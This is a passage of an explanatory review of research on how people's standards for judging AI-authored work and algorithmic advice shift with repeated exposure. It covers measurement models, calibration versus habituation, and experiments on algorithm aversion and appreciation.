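# How human judgments of AI-authored work change with repeated exposure

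## What a changing standard is and how it could be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce code, prose, pictures and medical advice, and people must judge the results. A software engineer accepts or rejects a change to a program, a reader rates a story, and a doctor follows or overrides a suggested diagnosis. Each applies a standard, meaning the quality they require before they approve, use or praise a piece of work. Many of them first encountered AI work only a few years ago and have seen a great deal of it since. Does this exposure to AI work change their standard?

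Standards for AI-authored work could relax because people find it reliable or stop paying attention to it. They could tighten because people learn its typical faults or tire of its style. They could also stay level, because people judged each item on its merits all along or because opposite pressures cancel out. Each outcome is measured relative to standards for human work. If an editor grows more lenient with every writer, human or machine, her standards have changed, but the change isn't specific to AI.

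### Three kinds of exposure

Exposure can mean seeing the same item again, using one system repeatedly, or encountering more AI work each year. A result about one kind of exposure may not apply to the others, because each gives the judge different information.

A person who looks at the same AI-made picture ten times may like it more by the tenth viewing merely because she has seen it before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. But she has learned nothing about whether the system makes good pictures, and she has no obvious reason to judge its next one more favorably.

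A radiologist who reads a thousand scans with the same AI tool has a track record to go on if she later finds out which of its suggestions were right. But that record can go out of date. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) point out that a software update can change a severity score from 3 to 2 for the same image. The radiologist's reading of the scores also shifts with practice. They expect her understanding to lag behind the tool, and they think experience could strengthen or weaken her tendency to follow it when it is wrong.

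Living among more AI work is harder to measure, because a person can experience it without using any AI system, just by reading the news and hearing colleagues talk. Researchers can study it by comparing groups of people from different years, but the AI systems also changed between those years, and the kind of person who takes part may have changed too.

### What studies measure

Researchers can't measure a standard directly, so they record something related to it: how much people like the work, how far they rely on it, whether they approve it, how much effort they spend checking it, or whether they can tell it from human work. It is easy to treat these measures as interchangeable, but doing so is often a mistake.

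For example, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divides reliance on AI advice into the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and a general tendency to accept advice whatever its quality. Accepting more advice improves a person's results when the AI is more accurate than they are, but can worsen them when it is less accurate. A rise in reliance could therefore be a sensible response to a good adviser, but researchers need separate information about accuracy to know whether it is.

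Telling AI work from human work is a skill, and a person can have it without holding any opinion about quality. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people guessing which of their online teammates are machines:

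d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of AI teammates that people label "AI", and the false-alarm rate is the share of human teammates they label "AI". The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, and the score is the hit rate's z value minus the false-alarm rate's. Someone who labels 70% of AI teammates and 30% of human teammates "AI" scores about 1.05. Someone who labels 90% of both groups "AI" scores zero because they are as likely to suspect a human as an AI.

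Measures can also move in opposite directions in the same people. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code (an AI system that writes code with little step-by-step direction), examined millions of interactions with its models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users had relaxed by the approval measure but had, if anything, grown more watchful by the interruption measure, perhaps because they had moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

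### The threshold model

A simple model shows why approval rates in particular are hard to interpret. A judge looks at an item, forms an impression of its quality, and approves it if the impression exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is the standard. If perceived quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the cut-off is c, then

approval rate = Φ((μ − c) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

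Suppose that approval rises from 30% to 37%. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise among people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. At 30% approval, the cut-off is 0.52 standard deviations above the average item. At 37%, it is 0.33 above, so the gap has narrowed by 0.19. The formula contains only the difference between μ and c, so the approval rates alone can't show which of them moved. The judge may have lowered the cut-off by 0.19, or the work may have improved by 0.19 while the cut-off stayed the same. The work may also have improved by 0.30 while the judge raised the cut-off by 0.11, in which case standards tightened even though approvals rose. A wider spread in quality could also produce the rise. If the average and the cut-off stay the same but the standard deviation grows by 58%, more items exceed the cut-off and approval again reaches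 37%.

A flat approval rate is poor evidence that people's standard has stayed the same. If AI work gets better and people approve no more of it than before, their standard has risen.

Approval rates and failure rates together can still leave open which way a standard moved. If approved code starts to break more often, the cut-off has not necessarily dropped. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) works through the same problem for police who search cars when the chance of finding contraband seems high enough. It constructs two imaginary situations. In both, police search "red" drivers at a suspected chance of 30%. The cut-off for "blue" drivers is 35% in the first situation and 25% in the second, so the bias runs in opposite directions. Yet both situations produce identical statistics: police search 71% of red and 64%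 of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The statistics match because the risk is spread differently among the drivers in each situation, and nobody observes that spread. Comparing early and late AI code raises the same difficulty as comparing the two groups of drivers.

Simoiu and colleagues address this problem by estimating cut-offs and risk distributions jointly from 4.5 million traffic stops, though their method requires assumptions about how police departments and groups of drivers differ. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, show that buyers' ratings of sellers rose over time in five online marketplaces, which could mean that buyers were happier or that they rated more leniently. In an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they attribute at least 35–45% of the increase to lower standards. They explain the lower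 standards mostly by the downsides of giving a bad rating for the rater, rather than by raters growing used to anything. Raters who had been candid in private began to inflate their ratings when these suddenly became public.

### Relative shift

To isolate what is special about AI, one has to subtract whatever happened to human work over the same period:

relative shift = (A₂ − A₁) − (H₂ − H₁)

The relative shift is (A₂ − A₁) − (H₂ − H₁), where A₁ and A₂ are the early and late judgments of AI work, and H₁ and H₂ are the early and late judgments of human work. If approval of AI work rises from 30% to 37% while approval of human work rises from 40% to 44%, the relative shift is +3 percentage points. A positive figure means that judgments of AI work became more favorable relative to judgments of human work.

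The subtraction removes anything that affects both kinds of work equally, such as a new company policy or a generally more lenient mood, but not an improvement that occurred only in AI work. In the threshold model, if the spread is unchanged, each bracket contains a change in quality minus a change in cut-off. The relative shift therefore combines differences in how much the work improved with differences in how much standards changed. It reflects standards alone only when researchers hold quality fixed or measure it separately.

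Percentage points can also mislead when AI and human work start from different levels. A rise from 30% to 37% is a shift of 0.19 standard deviations, but a rise from 90% to 97% is a shift of 0.60. Converting the rates to standard deviations before subtracting is safer when the starting levels are far apart.

### Justified trust and its trap

Some people check AI work less because they have found it reliable. Adjusting trust to match a source's track record is called calibration, and a small calculation shows how much it can reduce checking without any change in standards.

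A judge starts out unsure how often a system's work is faulty. Her belief is a Beta(2, 8) distribution, roughly the belief of someone who has seen ten items, two of them faulty, so she expects a fault rate of 20%. Checking an item costs her 1 and always reveals a fault if there is one. Letting a fault through costs 10. A check therefore pays for itself whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. Each faultless item lowers her estimate:

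expected fault rate after n faultless checks = 2 / (10 + n)

At the start, she would lose 2 on average by skipping a check and only 1 by checking, so she checks. After ten faultless items, her estimate is 2/20, or 10%, and the two options are equal. From then on, she does better by skipping the check. After forty faultless items, the estimate is 2/50, or 4%, and she loses only 0.4 on average by skipping. She minds a fault as much as she did on the first day, but to an outsider she looks like someone who used to inspect everything and now accepts it unchecked.

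She reaches the 4% estimate only if she checks all forty items, but her own reasoning gave her grounds to stop at ten. If she stops, her estimate stays at 10%, because she learns nothing about faults from items she doesn't check. If the true fault rate is 20%, about one judge in nine would still see ten clean items in a row (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%) and stop. Such a judge would believe the fault rate is half what it is, and would go on losing 2 per item to save 1. She also wouldn't notice if an update made the system worse, unless the faults came to light in some other way, such as user complaints.

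Careful people can make this mistake too. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (2015) describes a model of foxes that dig up burrows in search of rabbits and sometimes meet badgers instead. Even when every fox follows the best available rule, some meet several badgers early on, give up digging, and never find out that they live in a good place. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls the general pattern the hot stove effect, in which learners who avoid what they think is bad correct opinions that are too high but not opinions that are too low. He extends it to learners who still try the option they think is worse, but less often.

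A reviewer who rejects or approves AI code without reading it will keep a mistaken opinion of it, whether that opinion is too low or too high. Partial reading may not be enough to correct the mistake. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports an experiment in which a similar bias arose because people habitually attended to only some features of what they saw. A reviewer who looks at every AI contribution but checks only the formatting could go wrong in the same way.

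### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening of attention or response through repetition, whether or not the evidence justifies it. To an observer, it can look much like calibration. The standard scientific definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes from a 2009 paper, excludes tiredness of the senses or muscles, so a reviewer who skims only because they are tired has not habituated.

Biologists recognise habituation by several signs. According to *Learning in Plants*, it sets in faster when the stimulus repeats in rapid succession, the response recovers after a long pause, and a strong new stimulus can bring the response back. These signs suggest ways to tell habituation from calibration in people. A judge learns nothing about a system's fault rate during a two-week holiday, so if she is calibrated she should come back checking about as much as before, unless she suspects that the system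 changed while she was away. A habituated judge should come back more alert. Another test would be to show one group of judges a clean run of AI work and another group a run full of faults. Calibrated judges will check less in the first group and more in the second, while habituated judges will check less in both.

Low effort alone cannot distinguish between them, since our judge with the clean record was right to check less. Telling them apart requires a benchmark for how much checking is worth the effort. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* builds one for a flight simulation by assigning penalties to how operators divide their attention and working out the best division. Measured this way, operators with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that incurred higher penalties. Few studies of AI-authored work have a comparable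 benchmark, so the data often don't justify the word "complacency".

### Other explanations for the same numbers

Habituation and calibration are both changes in the judge. Several other things could produce the same figures.

AI work may have got better. Yu and colleagues concede that they have no direct measure of the quality of agents' code over time, and that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. Improvement also makes faults rarer, and rarity itself can move the cut-off. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as letters, items in simulated baggage or abnormalities in medical images. When targets became rare, people grew far more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from everything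 else did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction was very consistent.

Reviewers look for faults, so becoming more reluctant to report them means applying a laxer standard to the work. Feedback seems to strongly affect whether this happens. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had novices and medical professionals sort normal blood cells from cancerous ones. Both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when such cells became rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, they shifted little or not at all. In some tasks with less distinct categories, people without feedback have shifted the other way. For example, as blue dots became rare, they began to call purplish dots blue.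 As AI improves and faults become rarer, some reviewers could therefore overlook the remaining faults, and others could start treating quibbles as faults.

Workload could also explain a rise in approvals. A reviewer with a growing backlog may approve whatever looks acceptable to clear it, without thinking any better of AI. The relative shift will remove this effect if the pressure applies equally to human work, but may not if AI work makes up most of the backlog.

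The pool of judges may also change. Suppose strict judges, who approve 20% of AI work, do half the reviewing, and lenient judges, who approve 40%, do the other half. Overall approval is 30%. If the strict judges lose interest and do only 15% of the reviewing, overall approval rises to 37%, although no judge has changed their standard. Following the same individuals over time guards against this, but those who stay may not be typical.

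### The ideal test

To rule out all these explanations, an experiment would give judges work of fixed quality, with known faults in some items, and randomly label each item as human or AI work. It would repeat the test at several levels of exposure, using new items of matched quality so that no judge sees the same item twice. Ideally, it would also randomize how much AI work each judge sees between tests and how faulty that work is.

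Researchers who know which items are faulty can distinguish a lower standard from lost attention. Suppose half the items are faulty, and a reviewer at first flags 80% of the faulty items and 20% of the sound ones, so she approves half of all items. Later she approves 62.5%, a rise that either a lower standard or lost attention could produce. If she now flags 65% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones, her d′ is still about 1.7, so she can tell good from bad as well as before but has become readier to approve. If she instead flags 55% of the faulty items and still flags 20% of the sound ones, her d′ has fallen to about 1.0, so she has become worse at spotting faults.

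The explanations would then predict different results on the test items:

| Explanation | Items labelled AI | Items labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Lower standard for AI work | Judges approve more, whatever record they saw | Little change |
| Calibration | Judges approve more after a clean record, fewer after a faulty one | Little change |
| Habituation to AI work | Judges miss more faults, whatever record they saw, and recover after a pause | Little change, unless the habit spreads |
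| Heavier workload | Judges miss more faults | Judges miss more faults |
| Better AI work, or a different pool of judges | No change in the same judges | No change in the same judges |

Testing for calibration requires the extra variation in fault records because a label is evidence about an item's quality. A judge who has learned that a system is reliable may reasonably give its next item the benefit of the doubt, and so approve more AI-labelled items even when their quality is held constant.

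Parts of this design already exist. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code written by humans before ChatGPT's release, then rotated an AI label among 32 practitioners while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They did not score how many faults the practitioners found. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists an experiment in which 385 developers accepted or rejected both correct and incorrect code revisions under human or AI labels, the combination needed to calculate d′.

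Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) come closest so far to measuring a changing standard, in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. They asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs, and randomly varied whether a note said the author had used AI. The note made no detectable difference to the ratings. They suggest this is because the engineers were familiar with AI, which 97.8% of them already used to write code. But because nearly all of them used it, the experiment covers only one level of exposure. To argue that familiarity removed a penalty, they rely on an earlier study at another company, where engineers who had adopted AI showed almost no bias against it and those who had not adopted it did. Those engineers chose whether to adopt AI, so the ones who did may have viewed it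 favorably from the start.

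## The first experiments on advice from algorithms

Research on how people judge machine work began with forecasts. By the 2010s, psychologists had known for decades that simple statistical formulas usually predict better than people do, yet many people preferred not to use the formulas. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms. Many of them used no forecasting algorithms, but those that did made fewer errors.

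Two papers then reached seemingly opposite conclusions. A 2015 paper on algorithm aversion found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. Algorithm aversion here means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equal or worse advice from a person. A 2019 paper found algorithm appreciation, meaning that people gave advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people. The algorithms in both papers were much simpler than current AI systems. The 2015 paper used a statistical model, and the 2019 paper often used just an average of other people's guesses.

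### Watching a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read application data for real past students and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. The model's forecasts earned more on average, $1.78 compared with $1.38 for the participants'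 own.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. In the largest of the experiments, 1,036 online participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the model's average error was about half theirs. The feedback stage had ten forecasts this time, and the bet covered one further forecast. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the raw data, reports how many people in each group bet on the model, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts. The confidence ratings, which run from 1 to 5, come from Dietvorst and colleagues.

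| Forecasts seen first | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Own | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| Model's | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, had no detectable effect on people's bets. Comparing the first and last rows shows that confidence in the model was 0.39 points lower and confidence in oneself 0.02 points lower, a relative shift of −0.37 points. The relative shift was the same in the admissions experiment.

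Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the minority who had seen the model do worse. With that minority excluded, the rest were still significantly less likely to choose the model in three of the four experiments that allow the comparison. In the fourth, a smaller version of the airline experiment, the difference could have been due to chance. Some similar studies they had run earlier also gave weaker results, so they repeated the airline experiment with a larger sample.

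### Lower expectations or a higher standard

Part of the lost confidence was justified. Control participants in the large airline experiment expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, when the true figure was about 6. Participants who had seen only the model expected 15, which was much closer but still far too many. But experience made people's estimates of the model's average error less accurate. The model missed by about 4.4 ranks on average. Control participants guessed 5.1, while those who had seen both forecasters guessed 6.5.

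Lower expectations don't seem to explain the whole change, because the group that had seen both forecasters still thought, on average, that the model was better. They estimated its typical error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3, but 58% of them bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

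In terms of the threshold model, this looks like a higher cut-off for the algorithm as well as a lower estimate of its quality. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. It seems the model had to be clearly better to be chosen. But Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge a less interesting explanation. A confidence rating may not mean much from someone who has never seen the model perform, so two people who give the same rating may not hold the same belief.

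People may be harsher on the model because they doubt it can improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. If a formula can't learn, its error today is a reason to expect the same error tomorrow, whereas a person might do better next time. This reasoning is sensible for a fixed formula, but it doesn't justify picking a forecaster whose errors are twice as large. The ratings were exploratory, and the experiments did not test whether these beliefs caused the harsher judgments.

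### Identical advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, mostly asked people to adjust an estimate after hearing advice, which allowed them to measure how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120. She has moved 20 of the 40 units between her first guess and the advice, so her weight on advice is 20/40, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely. A weight of 0.5 averages the two estimates, which is generally the most accurate way to use advice from one randomly chosen person, but people tend to move only 30–35% of the way.

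In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged those guesses. The average weight on advice, meaning the fraction of the distance people moved from their first guess toward the advice, was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one.

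People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm in less obviously mathematical tasks. When they predicted the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 0.21 if they thought other people had. For predictions of how attractive one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected algorithm aversion.

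Logg and colleagues gave 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals the photograph task and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. This is not evidence that exposure to algorithms makes people resist their advice, because experience of forecasting is different from experience of using an algorithm, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

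People can also prefer algorithms and still trust them too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. According to Logg and colleagues, the best weights were 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm, so participants undervalued the algorithm much more than the person.

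### Why the findings are compatible

Logg and colleagues' participants did not see how well the algorithm had performed before they used its advice. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups had not seen the model's performance either, and they preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. So the two papers largely agree about people who have not seen how an algorithm performs. Logg and colleagues make this point, and complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

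Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without any feedback, 88% of participants bet on the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% bet on it over their own judgment. People were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence. Overconfidence can't explain all of the 2015 paper's results, however, because in one of its experiments 354 people chose between the model and somebody else's forecasts, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

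Choosing a source is also a different task from adjusting an estimate, because an all-or-nothing choice leaves no room for partial trust. Someone might give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a person's advice 0.30. By Logg and colleagues' measure, she appreciates algorithms. But she still gives more than half the weight to her own first estimate, so if she had to use either her estimate or the algorithm's, unaltered, she might well use her own. Consistent with this, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a finding that people can overcome their aversion if they are free to modify the algorithm's advice. Still, having to choose doesn't produce aversion by itself. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose between advice from another participant and advice from an algorithm, 39 chose the algorithm.

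### Later tests

Daschner and Obermaier (2022), in *Algorithm aversion?*, combined the two designs in an experiment with 389 people at a German university, who forecast demand for a product in two countries. The same advice was presented as coming from either a colleague or an algorithm. Its average error was 5.4%, 10.7% or 15.1%, making it better than, equal to or worse than the participants' own first forecasts. After the first forecast, participants learned how accurate they and the adviser had been.

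| Error of the advice | Weight on human advice, before and after feedback | Weight on algorithm's advice, before and after feedback | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 0.296, 0.392 | 0.383, 0.416 | −0.06 |
| 10.7% | 0.440, 0.277 | 0.424, 0.406 | +0.15 |
| 15.1% | 0.422, 0.277 | 0.452, 0.278 | −0.03 |

There was no reliable difference between the labels at the start. Bad advice then reduced both advisers' influence about equally. The two differed only at the middle level of accuracy, where the adviser labeled as human lost influence, the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues' result would suggest. This is close to the ideal comparison, because the advice was equally good under both labels. But the shift at the middle level was barely statistically significant, and a test across all three levels did not show that the effect of the label depended on accuracy. The safest interpretation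 is that people responded to the quality of the advice, with little sign of a special penalty for algorithms.

Other experiments did find a penalty for algorithms. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) did not replicate a general preference for human advice. But after a round of poor advice, its participants reduced the weight they gave to the algorithm much more sharply than the weight they gave to the human, according to *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024). Daschner and Obermaier suggest that timing may explain why their own result differed, since a sudden failure by a reliable adviser could do more damage than consistently mediocre advice.

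Gill and colleagues note that few experiments have repeated the dynamic part of the 2015 design, in which people see results and then decide again. In some of the experiments they review, reliance on algorithms drops faster after errors, while in others it grows after accurate predictions. These results are consistent if people react to both errors and accurate predictions, in which case the direction of the change depends on which of the two participants see.

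People also seem to condemn an algorithm's mistake more than the same mistake by a person. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) found significant aversion to algorithmic errors in two studies with 1,199 participants, and examined whether it depends on whether a person or an algorithm conventionally does the job. If it does, wider use of AI could soften the reaction even if AI errs just as often. The bias can be absent when there is no conspicuous error. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no evidence that people favored human answers to economic questions when given varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them.

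Whether people prefer a human or an AI depends greatly on which they believe performs better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed data that other researchers had presented as showing a consistent preference for human medical providers. People preferred the human when the two had equal records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better.

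Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this idea in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people favor AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and see no need for the task to be tailored to the individual. MIT Sloan's summary gives predicting future sales as an example. Coders rated each study's setting on these two conditions. On average, people favored AI by 0.27 standard deviations where both conditions held and favored humans by 0.50 elsewhere.

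The framework fits the averages better than it predicts single studies. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, an analysis without eight outliers gives the same average of 0.27 for the favorable settings, but the 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study in a setting that should suit AI could find mild aversion. Appreciation was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, which is a reason for caution about surveys.

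This meta-analysis includes both founding papers, and its framework suggests a way to connect them. People may expect an algorithm to be more capable than a person at forecasting, so they start out willing to use it. Watching it err lowers that expectation and can make them averse to using it. However, Qin and colleagues did not test this sequence. They compared settings with one another, and the moderators listed in the supplement do not include how much of the AI's work participants had seen.

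### How small the dose was

The exposure in these experiments was brief. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen none of the model's forecasts with people who had seen 10 or 15, and the laboratory versions took about 20 minutes in total. This comparison shows that a little experience can change people's choices, but not whether confidence would have kept falling, leveled off or recovered after the fifteenth forecast. Participants also bet only once, with no further feedback before payment, so anyone who gave up on the model too early could not discover the mistake. The hot stove effect describes this problem.

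The 2015 experiments also can't separate the effect of getting to know a model from the effect of seeing it fail, since everyone who saw the model perform also saw it err. Daschner and Obermaier's results suggest that the failures matter more. When an algorithm's advice had been better than their participants' own forecasts, the participants gave it no less weight after one round of feedback. In all of this work, forecasts had correct answers that the experimenters revealed at once, whereas people who read AI-written stories get no such correction.

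Logg and colleagues' experiments measured people's initial preferences, shaped by whatever experience they already had with tools such as search engines and film recommendations. They suspect that this experience matters, and suggest that people accept weather forecasts from computer models because such models have been widely used for decades, while fashion advice from an algorithm still seems strange. But they did not vary how familiar the technology was, and initial preferences are a poor guide to later ones. In an investment game described in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people were at first about equally likely to follow a human adviser (56%) and an algorithm (57.7%). By the seventh day of the game, they were 16.3 percentage points more likely to follow the algorithm.

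## Taking advice from the same algorithm for days or weeks

People who take advice from the same algorithm day after day can change their minds about it more than once. They might abandon it after a bad forecast, then return to it after seeing that its next nine forecasts were good. Participants in the one-bet experiments had no chance to do this. Several research teams have since followed people through a series of decisions, over periods ranging from 15 minutes to three weeks. Some found that people relied on the algorithm more over time, while others found that people remained reluctant to use it. Much of the difference seems to come from how quickly people could see whether the advice was good.

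### Human and algorithmic advisers with the same record

In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions for 18 days outside the laboratory. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm, and how accurate it was. People used inaccurate advice from an algorithm less than equally inaccurate advice from a human.

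Most of this penalty built up early. Chacon and colleagues describe it as logarithmic, which means that it followed a curve of the form

penalty on day d = a + b × ln(d)

On a logarithmic curve, about a quarter of the total change over 18 days happens between the first day and the second. Half has happened soon after the fourth day, and only 2% happens between the last two days. The researchers write that the effect tended to fade, but since the curve flattens without turning back, it is more likely that people quickly formed a low opinion of the algorithm and kept it than that they forgave it.

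*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) tested what happens when an algorithm makes one bad mistake and then performs well. Participants managed flood protection for a city and forecast the water level of a river ten times in a single online session. After each initial forecast they saw advice, labeled as coming from an algorithm for 42 people and from a human expert for 45. The advice was identical under both labels. The first piece of advice was so wrong that following it cost 30% of a participant's starting money, and the other nine were good.

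Leffrang and colleagues expected people to turn against the algorithm more sharply than against the expert after the bad first forecast, but they found no detectable difference. Between the second forecast and the tenth, the weight on advice shifted by 0.28 in the algorithm's favor, relative to the expert. That is large compared with the average weight of 0.36, but very uncertain. The standard error was 0.15, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate, and the estimate compares only two single rounds. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, so they could tell that the first forecast was an exception. Few people who use an algorithm at work see such a figure.

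The two results are compatible if people infer more from an algorithm's record than from a person's. Someone who thinks of an algorithm as consistent will take a run of good or poor forecasts as proof of its quality, but may attribute more of a human adviser's run to luck or mood. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the German demand-forecasting experiment suggests the opposite, since its moderately inaccurate human adviser lost more influence than the equally inaccurate algorithm.

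### When people can check the advice

A house-hunting experiment shows how closely people can track an algorithm's accuracy when its mistakes are easy to spot. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second chance for a first impression?*, asked 201 people to find rental housing in three sessions within a week. Each session had two searches, and in each search only one of twelve houses met all the requirements, such as a maximum rent and a nearby supermarket. Finding it earned a small bonus. Participants could look through the houses themselves or open a suggestion from an "intelligent system", which they could check or submit without checking.

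In each session, the system was either always right or always wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues randomly assigned people to eight groups, one for each possible order of right and wrong sessions. The table covers six of the groups.

| System in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | Opened the suggestion, first and last search | Submitted it after opening, first and last search |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 77%, 69% | 35%, 89% |
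| Wrong, right, right | 54%, 69% | 7%, 72% |
| Right, wrong, right | 79%, 58% | 42%, 93% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 71%, 63% | 12%, 73% |
| Right, right, wrong | 68%, 72% | 41%, 11% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 54%, 29% | 0%, 14% |

People whose system was always right opened its suggestions about as often at the end as at the beginning, but became far more willing to submit them. This rise alone could reflect either calibration or habituation, because people who check correct advice and people who have stopped checking both submit it. The group whose system failed in the third session helps distinguish the two. By the end of the second session, 71% of those who opened a suggestion submitted it. In the last search of the third session, when the suggestion was wrong, only 11% did, so most were still checking after two good sessions. However, they had seen only four correct suggestions, and checking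 a house against a list of three to five requirements takes little effort.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also measured trust on a seven-point scale after each session, and concluded that first impressions matter. People whose system was right only in the first session reported more trust, averaged over the three sessions, than people whose system was right only in the last. But this comparison favors an early success almost automatically, even if first impressions have no special influence. For example, someone might give every session equal weight, so that her trust always equals the share of sessions in which the system has been right so far. If only the first session is good, her trust goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, an average of 0.61. If only the last one is good, it goes from 0 to 0 to 1/3, an average of 0.11.

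A more informative comparison is between people whose systems had equally good overall records by the end. Two groups in the table each had one wrong session, either the first or the second, and ended on a right one. Among people who opened the suggestion in the last search, 13 of 18 submitted it if their system had been wrong in the first session, and 13 of 14 did if it had been wrong in the second (counts calculated from the published proportions). The difference suggests a lingering first impression, but with so few people it could easily be chance. Trust in the system that began badly rose in the second session and again in the third, which Tolmeijer and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that people gave it credit for seeming to improve.

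In *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time* (2022), Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider found a similar recovery among 474 people who bet on which crowdfunding projects would reach their funding goal. In each of seven rounds, participants chose between placing the bets themselves and leaving them to an algorithm, then saw how much the algorithm would have won. In the control group, the share choosing the algorithm rose from 50% in the first two rounds to 67% in the last two.

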